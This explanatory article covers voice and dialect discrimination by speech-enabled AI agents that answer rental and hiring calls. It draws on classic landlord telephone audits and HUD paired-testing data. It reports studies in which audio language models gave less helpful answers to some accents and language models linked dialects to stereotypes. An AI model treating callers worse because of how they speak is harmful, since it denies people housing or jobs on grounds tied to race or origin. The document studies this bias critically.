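# Voice and Dialect Discrimination in Speech-Enabled AI Agents

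## What a voice reveals and how voice agents process it

Voice and dialect discrimination means treating people worse because of how they speak. It also happens face to face, but it is especially easy by phone, where a landlord, employer or insurer often knows nothing about a caller except their voice. Some of those calls now go to voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations and carry out tasks such as answering questions, booking appointments and updating records. Speech carries cues to race, national origin, sex, region and class, and a model trained on human speech and writing can respond to those cues by treating callers unequally, whether or not its developers intended it.

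### One rental call

Suppose someone calls an apartment building on a Sunday night about a two-bedroom flat. The office is closed, so a voice agent answers. EliseAI's *AI for Centralized Property Management*, a product page from a company that sells such an agent to landlords, gives a fair idea of what happens next. The caller's phone turns the voice into a long list of numbers, which software turns into words or some other form that a language model (a program that produces text in reply to its input) can work with. The model classifies the request, and the system labels the call with an "intent", such as a tour, a late payment or a broken boiler. If the caller wants a tour, the agent books one in the calendar. It creates a guest card, the landlord's record of a prospective tenant, and logs the transcript. Staff on site take over conversations that get too complicated.

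A voice agent that answers rental calls can disadvantage a caller without refusing them. It decides whether a vague sentence counts as a request for a tour, how much detail to give about the deposit, whether to transfer the call to a person, and whether to call back. A caller who fares badly on all four will probably just think the building was a bit unhelpful.

Calls like this are routine in 2026. In March EliseAI announced a mobile app for leasing staff, organised around the work its AI has already done. The AI resolves routine conversations, schedules tours, follows up and triages the rest. In September the company launched Apollo, a broader agent that covers everything from leasing enquiries to work orders, according to *Proptech Unicorn EliseAI Launches AI Agent Apollo* (Russo, 2026). *How AI is changing the apartment search* (Swartz, 2026) describes chatbots that answer renters' questions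 and schedule tours, and reports that California is beginning to write rules for marketing apartments with AI. A British service takes out-of-hours repair calls for housing associations and councils, gives safety advice and forwards each report to the on-call team within seconds, according to *AI phone system handles tenant repairs for housing providers* (Loc, 2026). But *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026) features a renter who just wanted help from a human.

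Employers use similar tools. Allison Koenecke, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, told Axios for *AI can't hear everyone equally* that many of the largest US companies use HireVue, which transcribes applicants' recorded interview answers and scores them. HireVue's chief science officer replied that its assessments consider only job-related skills. Vendors of the housing products advertise them for triage, not for turning people down, but triage determines who reaches a person and how soon.

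### Accent, dialect and the listener's guess

An accent is the way a person pronounces a language, including both segmental features (vowels and consonants) and prosodic ones (intonation, pitch and cadence). Everyone has an accent, but *Speaking of accent* (Prinos, Patwari and Power, 2024) reviewed 22 papers on speech technology from 2022 and found that more than a quarter treated accent as something some people lack. None of the 22 defined the word. The sample is small, but it comes from leading venues in the field that builds speech recognisers. Prinos and colleagues also point out that accent depends on the listener, who mostly notices it when it differs from the accents they already follow easily. Human transcribers are listeners too, so their unfamiliarity with an accent can carry over into a recogniser trained on their transcripts.

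A dialect is broader than an accent. It is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and usually pronunciation. African American English, which older studies call AAVE or Black English Vernacular, is the rule-governed dialect of many Black Americans. Its speakers may drop the third-person *-s* from a verb, saying *she work late* for *she works late*, and may drop a *t* or *d* from a cluster of consonants. Mainstream US English, the prestige variety used in most US broadcasting and schooling, is also a dialect, and its speakers have accents too.

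Linguistic profiling means inferring a speaker's race or other identity from their speech and treating them accordingly. In *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes*, the linguist John Baugh notes that it often goes undetected because callers take a refusal at face value. He also describes landlords who let every call go to voicemail and called back only the white callers, presumably so they could later claim never to have spoken to anyone they turned away.

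The features that mark a dialect are learned, not inborn. *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) demonstrates this with a single speaker, which keeps vocal anatomy constant. Baugh, who grew up near Black and Latino neighbourhoods in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, recorded one sentence in African American English, Chicano English and mainstream US English. A group of 421 Stanford students heard these recordings among those of 20 other speakers and guessed each speaker's race and sex. They took Baugh for a Black, a Hispanic and a white man respectively, at least 84% of the time in each case. Listeners could also distinguish the dialects from the single word *hello*.

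In *Asymmetric cultural effects on perceptual expertise underlie an own-race bias for voices*, Perrachione, Chiao and Wong (2010) had twelve Black men and twelve white men of similar height, weight and age read the same ten sentences, then asked twenty listeners to sort the voices by race. Listeners often mistook some of the Black speakers for white, but almost never mistook white speakers for Black. Perrachione and colleagues argue that if the shape of the throat drove these guesses, the errors should have run both ways. This is weaker evidence than Baugh's three voices, because the listeners tended to answer "white" when in doubt, which would also produce lopsided errors. The argument does fit earlier measurements, which found no significant racial difference in the dimensions of the vocal tract.

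Differences between men's and women's voices are partly physical, because the length of the vocal tract and the density of the vocal folds affect pitch. Habit also plays a part: women who speak mainstream US English have breathier voices on average than men, which Purnell and colleagues consider learned behaviour.

A listener who guesses a speaker's identity from their voice is judging speech habits, and can be wrong. In *HUD v. Cox*, a 1991 housing case, the US housing department argued that a woman had known a man's race from his "distinctive vocal characteristics". The judge heard the man testify and noticed only an occasional trace of a Brooklyn accent. A wrong guess can still harm the speaker. Baugh describes an experiment that isolated the effect of listeners' beliefs by attaching different surnames to the same speech from second-language speakers of Mandarin. Listeners who saw a Uyghur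 surname rated the speaker as hardworking but less likely to get the job than one with a Chinese surname.

### Two ways to build a voice agent

A cascaded agent works in stages. Speech recognition software transcribes the user's words. A language model uses the transcript to select an action, such as checking the calendar, and write a reply. A speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this "chained" design to anyone who wants to inspect the text between stages or replace one component at a time.

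In a cascade, the language model that picks the action receives a transcript without the speaker's vowels, pitch or rhythm. This prevents less accent discrimination than it may seem to. A faithful recogniser transcribes *she work late* as *she work late*, so the dialect's grammar remains in the text. If the recogniser makes errors, the language model has no recording to check them against.

An audio language model takes sound as input. One part of the system converts the recording into numerical codes, and the model works directly from those codes, with no separate transcription stage. The accent therefore reaches the same model that decides what to do for the caller. OpenAI sells this design too, as well as a hybrid, GPT-Live, in which a live voice model handles the talking and delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. Bias is harder to look for in a hybrid because the backend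 may never receive the accent but still depends on a voice model that did.

Developers have practical reasons to choose either design. *Conversation Coach* (2026) compared the two in a system for practising difficult workplace conversations. In the slowest 1% of turns, delays reached 2.8 seconds or more with a single speech model and 7.6 seconds or more with the cascade. The cascade was better at staying in its assigned persona, even when it used a much weaker language model. Both designs are in current use. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents in simulated calls, compared eleven agents, four of which go natively from speech to speech, two from OpenAI and two from Google.

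Whether an audio language model actually makes use of the accent it receives is a separate matter. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, asked when such models do anything that a cascade could not. The key quantity is what Billa calls the acoustic surplus:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer to the task. I(A; Y) is the mutual information between audio and answer, meaning how much knowing the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer. When the surplus is near zero, the words alone are enough, and Billa hypothesizes that an audio model should then give the same answers, including the same mistakes, as a cascade that uses the same language model.

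One model, Ultravox, behaved much like its matching cascade. When sorting news stories by topic, the two had an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also found the transcript taking shape in the model's internal states. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed less with its cascade, scoring only 0.54 on judging whether film reviews were positive. These models were fairly small or older, and the tests concerned accuracy and background noise, so they don't show what effect accent has. They do show that a buyer can't assume a model responds to the voice just because it takes audio as input.

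Billa's quantity helps in thinking about the Sunday-night call, where nearly everything that should matter in a request for a tour is in the words. If two callers say the same thing and the agent treats them differently because of how they sound, the difference in treatment is hard to defend.

### Three routes to harm

An agent can mishear a speaker, judge the way they talk, or infer who they are and act on that. A fix for one of these problems may not help with the others.

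Mishearing has a standard measure, the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a caller says "I can pay the deposit on Friday" and the transcript reads "I can't pay deposit on a Friday." The transcript substitutes *can't* for *can*, deletes *the* and inserts *a*. Three errors over seven spoken words give a word error rate of about 43%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 116% for one audio model on Indian-accented English. That model sometimes answered the question it was supposed to transcribe.

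The example also shows the measure's main weakness, because it counts every word equally. A caller is unaffected if the recogniser misses *the*, but may lose the flat if it misses *can't*. One of Billa's test questions included the word "mountie", a clue that the answer was in Canada. Ultravox and its matching cascade both rendered the word as "Amante" and answered New York City instead of Toronto. OpenAI advises developers of a booking assistant to listen to the spoken confirmation and also check that the correct appointment was saved, because the two can differ. Recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others, and in a cascade those errors carry through to every later stage.

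A system can get every word right and still judge the speaker, giving a worse answer or a lower score because of how the person talks. In a cascade, dialect in the text triggers this. Researchers at Dalhousie University found that large language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). In an audio language model, the accent can also be a trigger. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues gave three such models the same questions in six accents, and the replies stayed polite but differed in how helpful they were.

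Inference means that the system assigns the speaker to a group, rightly or wrongly, and the assignment changes what happens next. The same experiment suggests that a model can discriminate on an accent without being able to name it. When asked to identify the accent, the models were right 19.4% of the time, against 16.7% for random guessing among six, and 171 of their 180 answers were "mainstream US English". One of them nevertheless identified the speaker's gender 98% of the time. The test used only one male and one female voice per accent, so the particular voices may explain some of the difference in helpfulness. Still, a developer who finds that a model can't identify where a caller comes from has learned little about how it will treat that caller.

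The routes can also interact. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) describes tests of models that use video to help transcribe speech. Pairing the same recordings with different faces changed the error rate, depending on the face's apparent ethnicity and gender. A phone agent usually has the speaker's name but not their face, while a video interview supplies both.

US law forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics, such as race or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A recogniser that garbles one group's speech more than another's looks like disparate impact, and an agent that sorts callers by ethnicity and acts on the result looks like disparate treatment.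 Judging the speech itself is harder to classify, because an accent is not a protected characteristic but often goes with one. The judge in *Cox*, whom Purnell and colleagues quote, called disparate treatment "volitional, not accidental", a conscious choice by someone who knows of the complainant's minority status. When software handles the Sunday-night call alone, it is not obvious who that person would be.

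## Rental enquiries by telephone in different dialects

The best-known evidence that landlords act on the dialects they recognise comes from John Baugh, the linguist whose three voices the Stanford students sorted so reliably. According to Stanford Magazine's *Using Linguistics to Fight Housing Discrimination* (2003), Baugh, who is African American, had just arrived at Stanford as a visiting fellow in 1988 when he telephoned four landlords advertising apartments in the local papers. When he went to see the properties, he was told they were no longer available. A lawyer told him to sue, but he decided to do research instead. Over the next year he rang landlords around San Francisco Bay in African American English, Chicano English (a variety common in Mexican American communities) and mainstream US English.

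Social psychologists had been using a version of this method since about 1960. They played people recordings in English and French, without revealing that the same person spoke in both, and asked them to rate the speaker. Soukup explains that because the speaker and the text were held constant, the researchers could presumably attribute any difference in the ratings to attitudes towards the languages. Each version of the message is called a guise. Baugh also used a single speaker, but replaced the ratings with the landlord's decision whether to show the apartment, which had consequences for the landlord.

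### Three calls to each landlord

Baugh took listings from newspaper classifieds in five places. He called each landlord three times, once per dialect, in varying order and with at least half an hour between calls. He used a different pseudonym and return number for each dialect, and opened every call with "Hello, I'm calling about the apartment you have advertised in the paper." Purnell and colleagues published the results in 1999 as the first of four experiments. They report the percentage of calls that led to a confirmed appointment, and the counts in brackets are calculated from those percentages.

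| Place | White residents | Listings | African American English | Chicano English | Mainstream US English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 118 | 79.3% (93 or 94) | 61.9% (73) | 57.6% (68) |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 211 | 72.0% (152) | 58.3% (123) | 68.7% (145) |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 310 | 63.5% (197) | 53.2% (165) | 71.9% (223) |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 263 | 48.3% (127) | 31.9% (84) | 63.1% (166) |
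| Woodside | 94.7% | 87 | 28.7% (25) | 21.8% (19) | 70.1% (61) |

The experiment covered 989 listings and almost 3,000 calls, with each landlord called once in each of the three dialects. The paper labels the listings column as the total number of calls for each place, which suggests a third as many calls. But if the three dialects shared those totals, every total would be a multiple of three, and only Woodside's 87 is. Even there, each dialect would have 29 calls, and no whole number of appointments out of 29 comes to 70.1% (20 gives 69.0% and 21 gives 72.4%). With 87 calls per dialect, the Woodside percentages come out exactly. Fourteen of the fifteen percentages work this way. The exception is East Palo Alto's 79.3%, which falls between 93 and 94 appointments out of 118 and may be a slip.

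The mainstream voice got appointments at similar rates everywhere, from 58% to 72%. The African American voice's rate ranged from 79% in East Palo Alto to 29% in Woodside, a small, wealthy and almost entirely white town. The mainstream voice got more than three times as many appointments as the Chicano voice in Woodside, but the fewest of the three in East Palo Alto. Across all five places, the African American voice trailed the mainstream one by only about 7 points (60% against 67%), because landlords in East Palo Alto, and very slightly in Oakland, preferred it. An average over a whole metropolitan area can therefore hide large differences between places.

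Purnell and colleagues compare each rate with 50%, which they treat as the chance level, and report no significance test for the calls. The mainstream caller's success at the same listings is a better baseline, because landlords with an empty apartment don't accept or refuse callers at random. The Woodside result looks worse against that baseline.

The paper also doesn't report how often the same landlord said yes to two voices. In Woodside, 61 landlords agreed to show the apartment to the mainstream caller and 25 to the African American caller. If all 25 agreed to both, then 36 of the 87 landlords refused only the African American caller and none refused only the mainstream caller. If the overlap was as small as the totals permit, 61 landlords agreed only to the mainstream caller, 25 agreed only to the African American caller, and one refused both. The first case looks like a firm policy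 among two-fifths of landlords, while the second looks like a market that heavily favours the mainstream caller but where apartments are rented between calls and landlords change their minds. The mainstream voice had an advantage in either case, since a split as lopsided as 61 to 25 would occur less than once in a thousand tries if neither voice had one. The San Francisco result is less clear, because its gap of 26 appointments between the mainstream and African American voices could be luck if few landlords said yes to both.

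The reason the rates vary by place is less clear. Purnell and colleagues point out that success in the two minority dialects tracks the ethnic make-up of each place. With only five places, though, it is hard to separate the residents' race from rents, and perhaps from who the landlords were. A landlord in an expensive town might have used the caller's dialect to guess his income rather than his race, which would still be judging him by how he talked.

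The Chicano voice fits the pattern less well. It did worse than the African American voice in every place, including the three where Hispanic residents outnumbered Black ones. Segregation statistics from the 1980 census had suggested the opposite. In the San Francisco area, Hispanic and white residents scored 0.40 on an index where 0 means that two groups live in the same neighbourhoods and 1 means complete separation, while Black and white residents scored 0.72. The paper's other three experiments may explain the result.

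### From one sentence to one word

Purnell and colleagues ran the second experiment, with the 421 students, partly to find out whether Baugh's guises were fair samples of the dialects or exaggerated stereotypes. With six possible answers, a guesser would score about 17%. Baugh's African American voice scored 84%, within the range of four other speakers of the dialect (77% to 97%). His mainstream voice scored 86%, in the middle of five others. His Chicano voice scored 91%, higher than the two other Chicano speakers in the published results (86% and 79%).

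For the third experiment they cut the word *hello* out of Baugh's recordings. It lasted 414 milliseconds on average. Fifty undergraduates at the University of Delaware, all of them white native speakers of mainstream US English, heard ten recordings per dialect, four times each, and named the dialect every time. That makes 6,000 judgements, of which 72% were right, against 33% for guessing. The overall figure conceals large differences, which show up in the shares for each dialect:

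| What Baugh spoke | Heard as African American English | Heard as Chicano English | Heard as mainstream US English |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 46% | 12% | 42% |
| Chicano English | 14% | 80% | 6% |
| Mainstream US English | 10% | 2% | 88% |

Listeners identified the African American *hello* more often than chance would predict, but less than half the time. Most of their errors were taking it for mainstream. This is partly because they favoured that answer, giving it 45% of the time when it was correct for only a third of the recordings. Purnell and colleagues suggest that mainstream may serve as a neutral default. The task was also easier for the listeners than it would be for a landlord, because they heard the same man switch between dialects repeatedly and could compare.

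Purnell and colleagues use this result to explain the appointment figures for Chicano English. Baugh's Chicano English was easier to identify than his African American English, so landlords may have reacted to it more. Purnell and colleagues warn that it could therefore be misleading to conclude that Hispanic callers face more discrimination than Black callers. This explanation seems plausible, but it has the awkward implication that the size of the penalty depends partly on how pronounced the caller's dialect is.

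Landlords presumably had more to go on than *hello*, since they heard at least a full sentence.

The fourth experiment looked for what the listeners were picking up. Purnell and colleagues took 28 acoustic measurements of the thirty *hello* recordings, and four differed between the dialects:

- The second formant of the first vowel. A formant is a resonance of the vocal tract, and the second one rises as the tongue moves forward. It averaged 1,195 Hz in mainstream US English, 1,445 Hz in African American English and 1,498 Hz in Chicano English, so in the last two the vowel moves towards the one in *hay*.
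- The position of the pitch peak. It came 49% of the way through the word in African American English, 53% in mainstream and 56% in Chicano English, roughly the difference between *HELlo* and *helLO*.
- The length of the first syllable, which was 115 milliseconds in African American English and about 90 in the other two.
- The harmonic-to-noise ratio, meaning how much of the sound is regular vibration and how much is noise. It was lowest in African American English, at 12.1 decibels against 13.6 and 13.9.

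The vowel accounted for 37% of the variance, and the other three for 14% to 16% each. Those three are less reliable, because one or two of 28 measurements would pass the usual 5% level by luck on average, and only the vowel would remain significant after a correction for that. Purnell and colleagues also consider the vowel their best cue. But it doesn't separate Chicano from African American English, and nothing they measured explains why listeners so often took the African American *hello* for mainstream. When a University of Michigan interviewer asked what in a voice conveys race, Kelly Wright, a linguist who has measured speech rate, tone and vowel length, said, "We really don't know!"

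### Callers whom listeners misplace

A 2004 review of 30 studies generally supports the idea that Americans are good at telling a speaker's race from speech, according to *Perception in Black and White*. They are much less accurate with some speakers. Holt and Bent (2022) played single words such as *heed* and *hood*, spoken by 24 Black and white people from two parts of North Carolina, to listeners from North Carolina and Indiana. The listeners identified the race of white speakers from both areas, and of Black speakers from the east, with about 80% accuracy. Accuracy was just above 55% for Black speakers from the west, whose vowels resemble those of their white neighbours. In *Sounding Black*, where every speaker was Black, listeners identified the speakers as Black 61.3% of the time and judged the British speakers to be white slightly more often than Black.

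Some Black callers would get past a landlord who screens by voice and others wouldn't, depending on where the caller and the landlord grew up. Callers whom listeners identify as Black can also be treated worse without being refused outright. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Prof looks at housing access* (2001) describes what happened to Anita Henderson, an African American researcher who speaks standard English. An agent who met her in person said nothing cheaper than the most expensive apartment was available, but when she phoned back, she found that cheaper ones were. For her dissertation on the subject, Henderson played people recordings of Black and white speakers counting from one to twenty. Listeners could tell the speakers' race, and listeners of all races, including Black listeners, rated those they took for Black as less intelligent or likely to be on less ambitious career paths.

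### Accent and grammar in Philadelphia

Baugh opened every call with the same words, so his experiment reveals little about the effect of grammar. In the spring of 1999, a class at the University of Pennsylvania tested accent and grammar separately. The sociologist Douglas Massey, the postdoctoral fellow Garvey Lundy and their undergraduate students called the agents for 79 advertised units in and around Philadelphia. Massey and Lundy (2001), in *Use of black English and racial discrimination in urban housing markets*, compared men and women speaking three varieties of English, with six callers per unit and 474 calls in total.

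Penn Today's *University of Pennsylvania Study Finds Evidence Of Telephone-Based Discrimination in Housing Rentals* describes the students' theory that rental agents infer a caller's race and class from speech. Under this theory, a caller with a Black pronunciation and standard grammar, which the study calls Black Accented English, sounds Black and middle-class, while a caller with a Black pronunciation and nonstandard grammar sounds Black and poor. Black students read the script in one of these two ways, and white students read it in white middle-class English. The life histories, incomes and rent requirements were the same for all callers.

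Penn Today's *Speech patterns trigger housing discrimination* gives the share of callers who ended up with an offer to inspect an apartment:

| Variety | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White middle-class English | 76% | 60% |
| Black Accented English | 63% | 57% |
| Black English Vernacular | 44% | 38% |

Adding Black English Vernacular grammar to a Black accent lowered callers' success rate by 19 percentage points for both sexes. The accent alone lowered it by 13 points for men and 3 for women. With 79 calls in each group, sampling error on any such comparison is around 7 or 8 points, so the grammar effect is fairly solid, the accent effect for men is borderline, and the accent effect for women could easily be zero. White women did about as badly as Black men with standard grammar. The largest gap, 38 points, was between white men and women speaking Black English Vernacular, who had to make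 two calls for every one a white man made.

In Philadelphia, grammar hurt callers more than accent did, and grammar is the part of a dialect that remains after transcription. The result therefore matters for cascaded agents, though a language model will not necessarily react to grammar as rental agents did in 1999.

Nearly half the time, the students first reached voicemail. They left messages asking for a return call and tried at least three times before giving up. Black callers were less likely to get through to an agent and, once they did, less likely to be told that the unit was available. Massey argued that landlords could simply ignore messages from people who sounded Black, "thus letting a machine do the racial screening." In 1999 the machine only stored the message, and a person listened to it and decided whether to call back, but a voice agent does those steps too.

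Among callers who got through, agents quoted poor Black women an average of $32 more per application than white middle-class men. Agents raised credit as a possible problem, unprompted, with 3% of white men, 5% of white women, 10% of Black men, 21% of middle-class Black women and 23% of lower-class Black women. Penn Today also reports that Black women were about 16 times more likely than white men to hear about credit, but these percentages give a ratio of less than eight. The larger number may come from a statistical model, and any ratio based on the 3% is unreliable because it represents only about two men out of at most 79 calls. Writing for the Population Reference Bureau (2000), Massey adds that only Black women in the class heard remarks hinting at promiscuity, drug use and welfare receipt.

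### Dialect and neighbourhood in Knoxville

Baugh found that the African American voice did best in East Palo Alto. Wright found something similar in Knoxville, Tennessee, where she grew up. She collected 90 Craigslist rental ads with phone numbers from three neighbourhoods that differ in class and demographics. She then called the property managers herself in African American English, mainstream US English and Southern American English, all of which are her own dialects. She asked about the unit and the neighbourhood, and recorded whether she got a viewing appointment.

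The two non-mainstream voices did significantly better in neighbourhoods whose residents matched them. African American English, for example, helped in a part of the city associated with Black residents. Wright calls this local prestige, meaning that a way of speaking that counts against a caller in one postcode can help in another. The result fits the Bay Area pattern and makes it hard to maintain that landlords everywhere penalise nonstandard speech. But if a voice helps callers mainly where people already sound like that, the effect is to keep people where they are.

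Wright also had listeners rate the three voices, all spoken by the same woman, on qualities that rental professionals had named as desirable in a national survey. Listeners rated the mainstream voice best overall and the Southern one close or equal to it on several qualities. They found the African American voice pleasant, but also the least trustworthy, least attractive and least confident.

Her accounts differ on whether listeners accurately identify a speaker's protected class from the voice alone. In the University of Michigan interview, she said that they do. In her published analysis of the audit, she was more cautious, writing that listeners formed three distinct character profiles but did not accurately or consistently identify things like race. The published finding is more interesting because it means a landlord can judge a caller unfavourably without working out the caller's protected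 class. The audio models that couldn't name an accent but still gave its speakers less helpful answers behaved similarly. The finding also fits poorly with court cases such as *HUD v. Ross* and *HUD v. Cox*, which depended partly on whether the landlord had identified the caller's protected class from the voice.

### Objections to the telephone experiments

Baugh designed the experiment, made the calls and had himself been denied apartments by landlords. He could have unintentionally sounded a little less friendly, or given up a little sooner, in the dialects he expected to fail. The paper specifies only his opening sentence. To produce the observed pattern by accident, he would have had to be more personable in African American English when calling East Palo Alto than when calling Woodside. That would have been easier than it first seems, because he knew which town he was calling and his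 hypothesis was that success would vary by town.

In all of these studies, the callers knew what was being tested and could have influenced the results. Wright made her own calls, and the Philadelphia callers had come up with the theory themselves, though they read from a script, which limits the problem. Massey reports that the white students were shocked by the results and mostly said they wouldn't have believed them beforehand, which is slight evidence that they weren't steering the calls. The Black students, whose calls fared worst, said the results confirmed their experience.

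Baugh's guises may have exaggerated the dialects. Purnell and colleagues raised this concern themselves and answered that students recognised his guises about as often as they recognised other speakers. This is only a partial answer, because people also recognise caricatures easily. It does rule out that the African American and mainstream guises were unusually recognisable. The Chicano guise was slightly more recognisable than usual, which Purnell and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the appointments. Ladegaard has a related complaint that early guise research in general treated dialects as a way to get at private attitudes and paid little attention to the speech itself. A label such as "African American English" covers many ways of talking, and each of these studies tested a few of them.

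The main limitation of Baugh's design is that it depends on one speaker, so it can't show how landlords treat other people. Holt, Bent and colleagues (2024) make this point about the *hello* recordings in *Race Identification in American English*, and add that comparing a nonstandard Black dialect with standard English is lopsided. They would rather compare Black and white speakers from the same area. The Philadelphia study has the opposite weakness because it used several callers. Their voices differed in more than dialect, and the white and Black callers were different people. Because the two studies have different weaknesses and both found a penalty, they support each other more than two studies of the same design would.

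Baugh wanted more speakers as well. By 2003 he had a $500,000 grant, and his students were collecting voices from all 50 states for an online survey of how people perceive them, which he hoped would serve as evidence in court. In *Voice discrimination in the housing market*, Wright and McGowan (2017) announced a replication of the 1999 paper with more cities, regions and speakers, and a survey of rental professionals to find out who answers the phone. The Knoxville audit added a city, a region and a survey, but it again relied on one speaker.

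Finally, the phone studies describe old rental markets. Baugh called about newspaper ads in the late 1980s and the Philadelphia students made their calls in 1999, when renters practically had to phone to ask about an apartment. Much of the newer evidence comes from written enquiries. J-PAL's *Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets* describes an experiment by Peter Christensen, who sent 25,428 fictional enquiries to 8,476 online listings, three per listing, under distinctively Black, Hispanic or white names. Property managers were significantly less likely to reply to enquiries under Black or Hispanic names. Baugh's *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes* cites a similar result from four German cities, where callers with Turkish names got fewer viewings than callers with American names, who got fewer than callers with German names. These studies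 make it unlikely that landlords have stopped discriminating, but a name is a different cue from a voice and reaches the landlord in a different way. The largest body of US data on voices comes from the government. In that data, *Does Housing Discrimination Exist Based on the “Color” of an Individual’s Voice?* (Bavan, 2007) found that about 97% of testers got an appointment by phone regardless of race, but the testers had not been chosen for how they spoke.

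## Paired testing of landlords by the US housing department

Since 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has sponsored four national studies in which trained people pose as homeseekers and record how landlords and estate agents treat them. These studies are far bigger than the telephone experiments, and the 97% appointment rate in the 2000 data seems to contradict the telephone results.

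### How a paired test works

In a paired test, two testers who are alike except for one characteristic make the same request, and researchers compare how they fare. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) explains that researchers recruit testers who can pass for ordinary homeseekers and train them to ask about an advertised home, then about similar ones. Some studies hide their purpose from the testers, but HUD's 1989 and 2000 studies didn't, partly because testers of different races trained together and would have guessed it. Supervisors also wanted testers to be prepared for bad treatment. In 1989, for example, an agent saw a Black tester get out of a car, jumped into their own car and drove off.

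The researchers then draw a random sample of advertisements, from newspapers in 2000 and from sites such as Craigslist in 2012. Each advertisement becomes one test. For each test, staff give both testers a new story, with an income, a job and a family that qualify them for the home. In the national studies the minority tester always gets a slightly higher income, so income can't explain an agent's preference for the white tester. The testers contact the agent separately, usually in random order. Without talking to each other, they each fill in a form about what the agent said and showed them, and a manager then goes through it with them.

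Paired testing can't show which tenant a landlord would choose, because testers can't legally put false information on a rental application and so must stop before that point. Researchers also can't assign race at random, so the white and minority testers may differ in ways the researchers didn't match. Economists disagree about how much this matters. For the 2000 study, HUD recorded some testers' real incomes and education, and adjusting for these changed the results little. HUD assigned the testers in each pair similar finances and, in 2012, matched them on sex and age, but it didn't match their voices.

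### Testing for research and testing for evidence

A national study that measures how common discrimination is needs a representative sample of landlords, and every test has to follow the same script. Testing to gather evidence for a legal case usually starts with a complaint about one landlord. Investigators can adapt these tests as they go and test the same office repeatedly, though even one careful test can be persuasive in court.

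Oh and Yinger give an example from 2009, when staff at Geneva Terrace, an apartment complex in La Crosse, Wisconsin, told a Black couple over the phone that they had no vacancies. A white friend phoned the office and was told there were some. The couple phoned again 15 minutes later, and staff turned them away again. A fair-housing group from Milwaukee confirmed the pattern with two tests, and the couple received $47,500. It is unclear whether staff inferred the couple's race from their voices or their names.

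Private non-profit groups do much of this testing, and ran more than 5,000 tests in 2006. The US Justice Department has had its own testing programme since 1992. By 2014 it had brought 98 cases based on evidence from the tests and recovered more than $12.9 million.

### Gross and net measures

A single test can mislead. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes a test in which an agent showed a white tester a two-bedroom and a one-bedroom apartment. Two hours later, the agent told a Hispanic tester at the same office that nothing was available. The difference suggests discrimination, but someone could have rented the apartments between the two visits.

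Researchers therefore report two figures. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the agent favoured the white tester. The net measure is that share minus the share in which the agent favoured the minority tester. Suppose that agents systematically favour the white tester in a share *w* of tests and the minority tester in a share *m*, and that luck favours each of them in a further share *r*. Then:

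gross measure = w + r

net measure = (w + r) − (m + r) = w − m

The gross measure overstates systematic discrimination against minority testers by *r*, the contribution of luck. The net measure understates it by *m*, because landlords who prefer minority tenants offset those who reject them. Baugh's results in East Palo Alto suggest that some landlords may well prefer minority tenants. If agents steer white renters away from some neighbourhoods and Black renters away from others, the net measure could be close to zero even if discrimination is widespread.

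Researchers can estimate how much of a difference in treatment is luck by sending three testers, two of the same race, since race can't explain a difference between those two. They tried this at two sites in 2002. Pitingolo and Ross (2015) say in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* that the pilot gave no sign that the net measure was too low. Two sites provide limited evidence, but Turner and colleagues also concluded that gross measures contain a lot of luck, and they put more weight on net ones.

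### What the four studies found

The 2000 study's first phase ran 4,600 tests in 20 metropolitan areas. Agents consistently favoured the white renter over the Black renter in 21.6% of tests, down from 26.4% in 1989. For Hispanic renters the figure was 25.7%, about the same as in 1989. These are gross measures, and HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) gives net measures for 2000 of 8% for Black renters and 14% for Hispanic renters.

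Oh and Yinger compare the treatment of Black and white renters on two outcomes that all four studies recorded:

| Study | Only the white tester heard the advertised home was available: gross | Net | White tester saw more homes: gross | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 30% | 19% | 27% | 6% |
| 1989 | 19% | 7% | 34% | 19% |
| 2000 | 12% | 4% | 23% | 7% |
| 2012 | 5% | 0% | 18% | 3% |

Flat refusals have become much rarer. The gap in homes shown grew between 1977 and 1989, possibly because agents who had stopped turning Black renters away were now showing them fewer homes. The trend is approximate because the testing methods also changed. In the 1977 rental tests, for instance, the Black tester always went first. If someone else rented the apartment between visits, the white tester missed out, so the true gap that year may have been wider than the measured one.

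The 2012 study was the largest, with 8,047 tests in 28 metropolitan areas, 4,838 of them for rentals. Testers tried to make an appointment by telephone or email, then visited, then asked to see whatever was available. Pitingolo and Ross break down the rental results, and the last three columns here are net measures in percentage points:

| Outcome | White tester favoured over Black | Black tester favoured over white | Net, Black | Net, Hispanic | Net, Asian |
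|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got an appointment | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Heard of at least one available home | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Heard of more homes | 27.5% | 18.5% | 9.0 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| Saw more homes | 16.9% | 14.1% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

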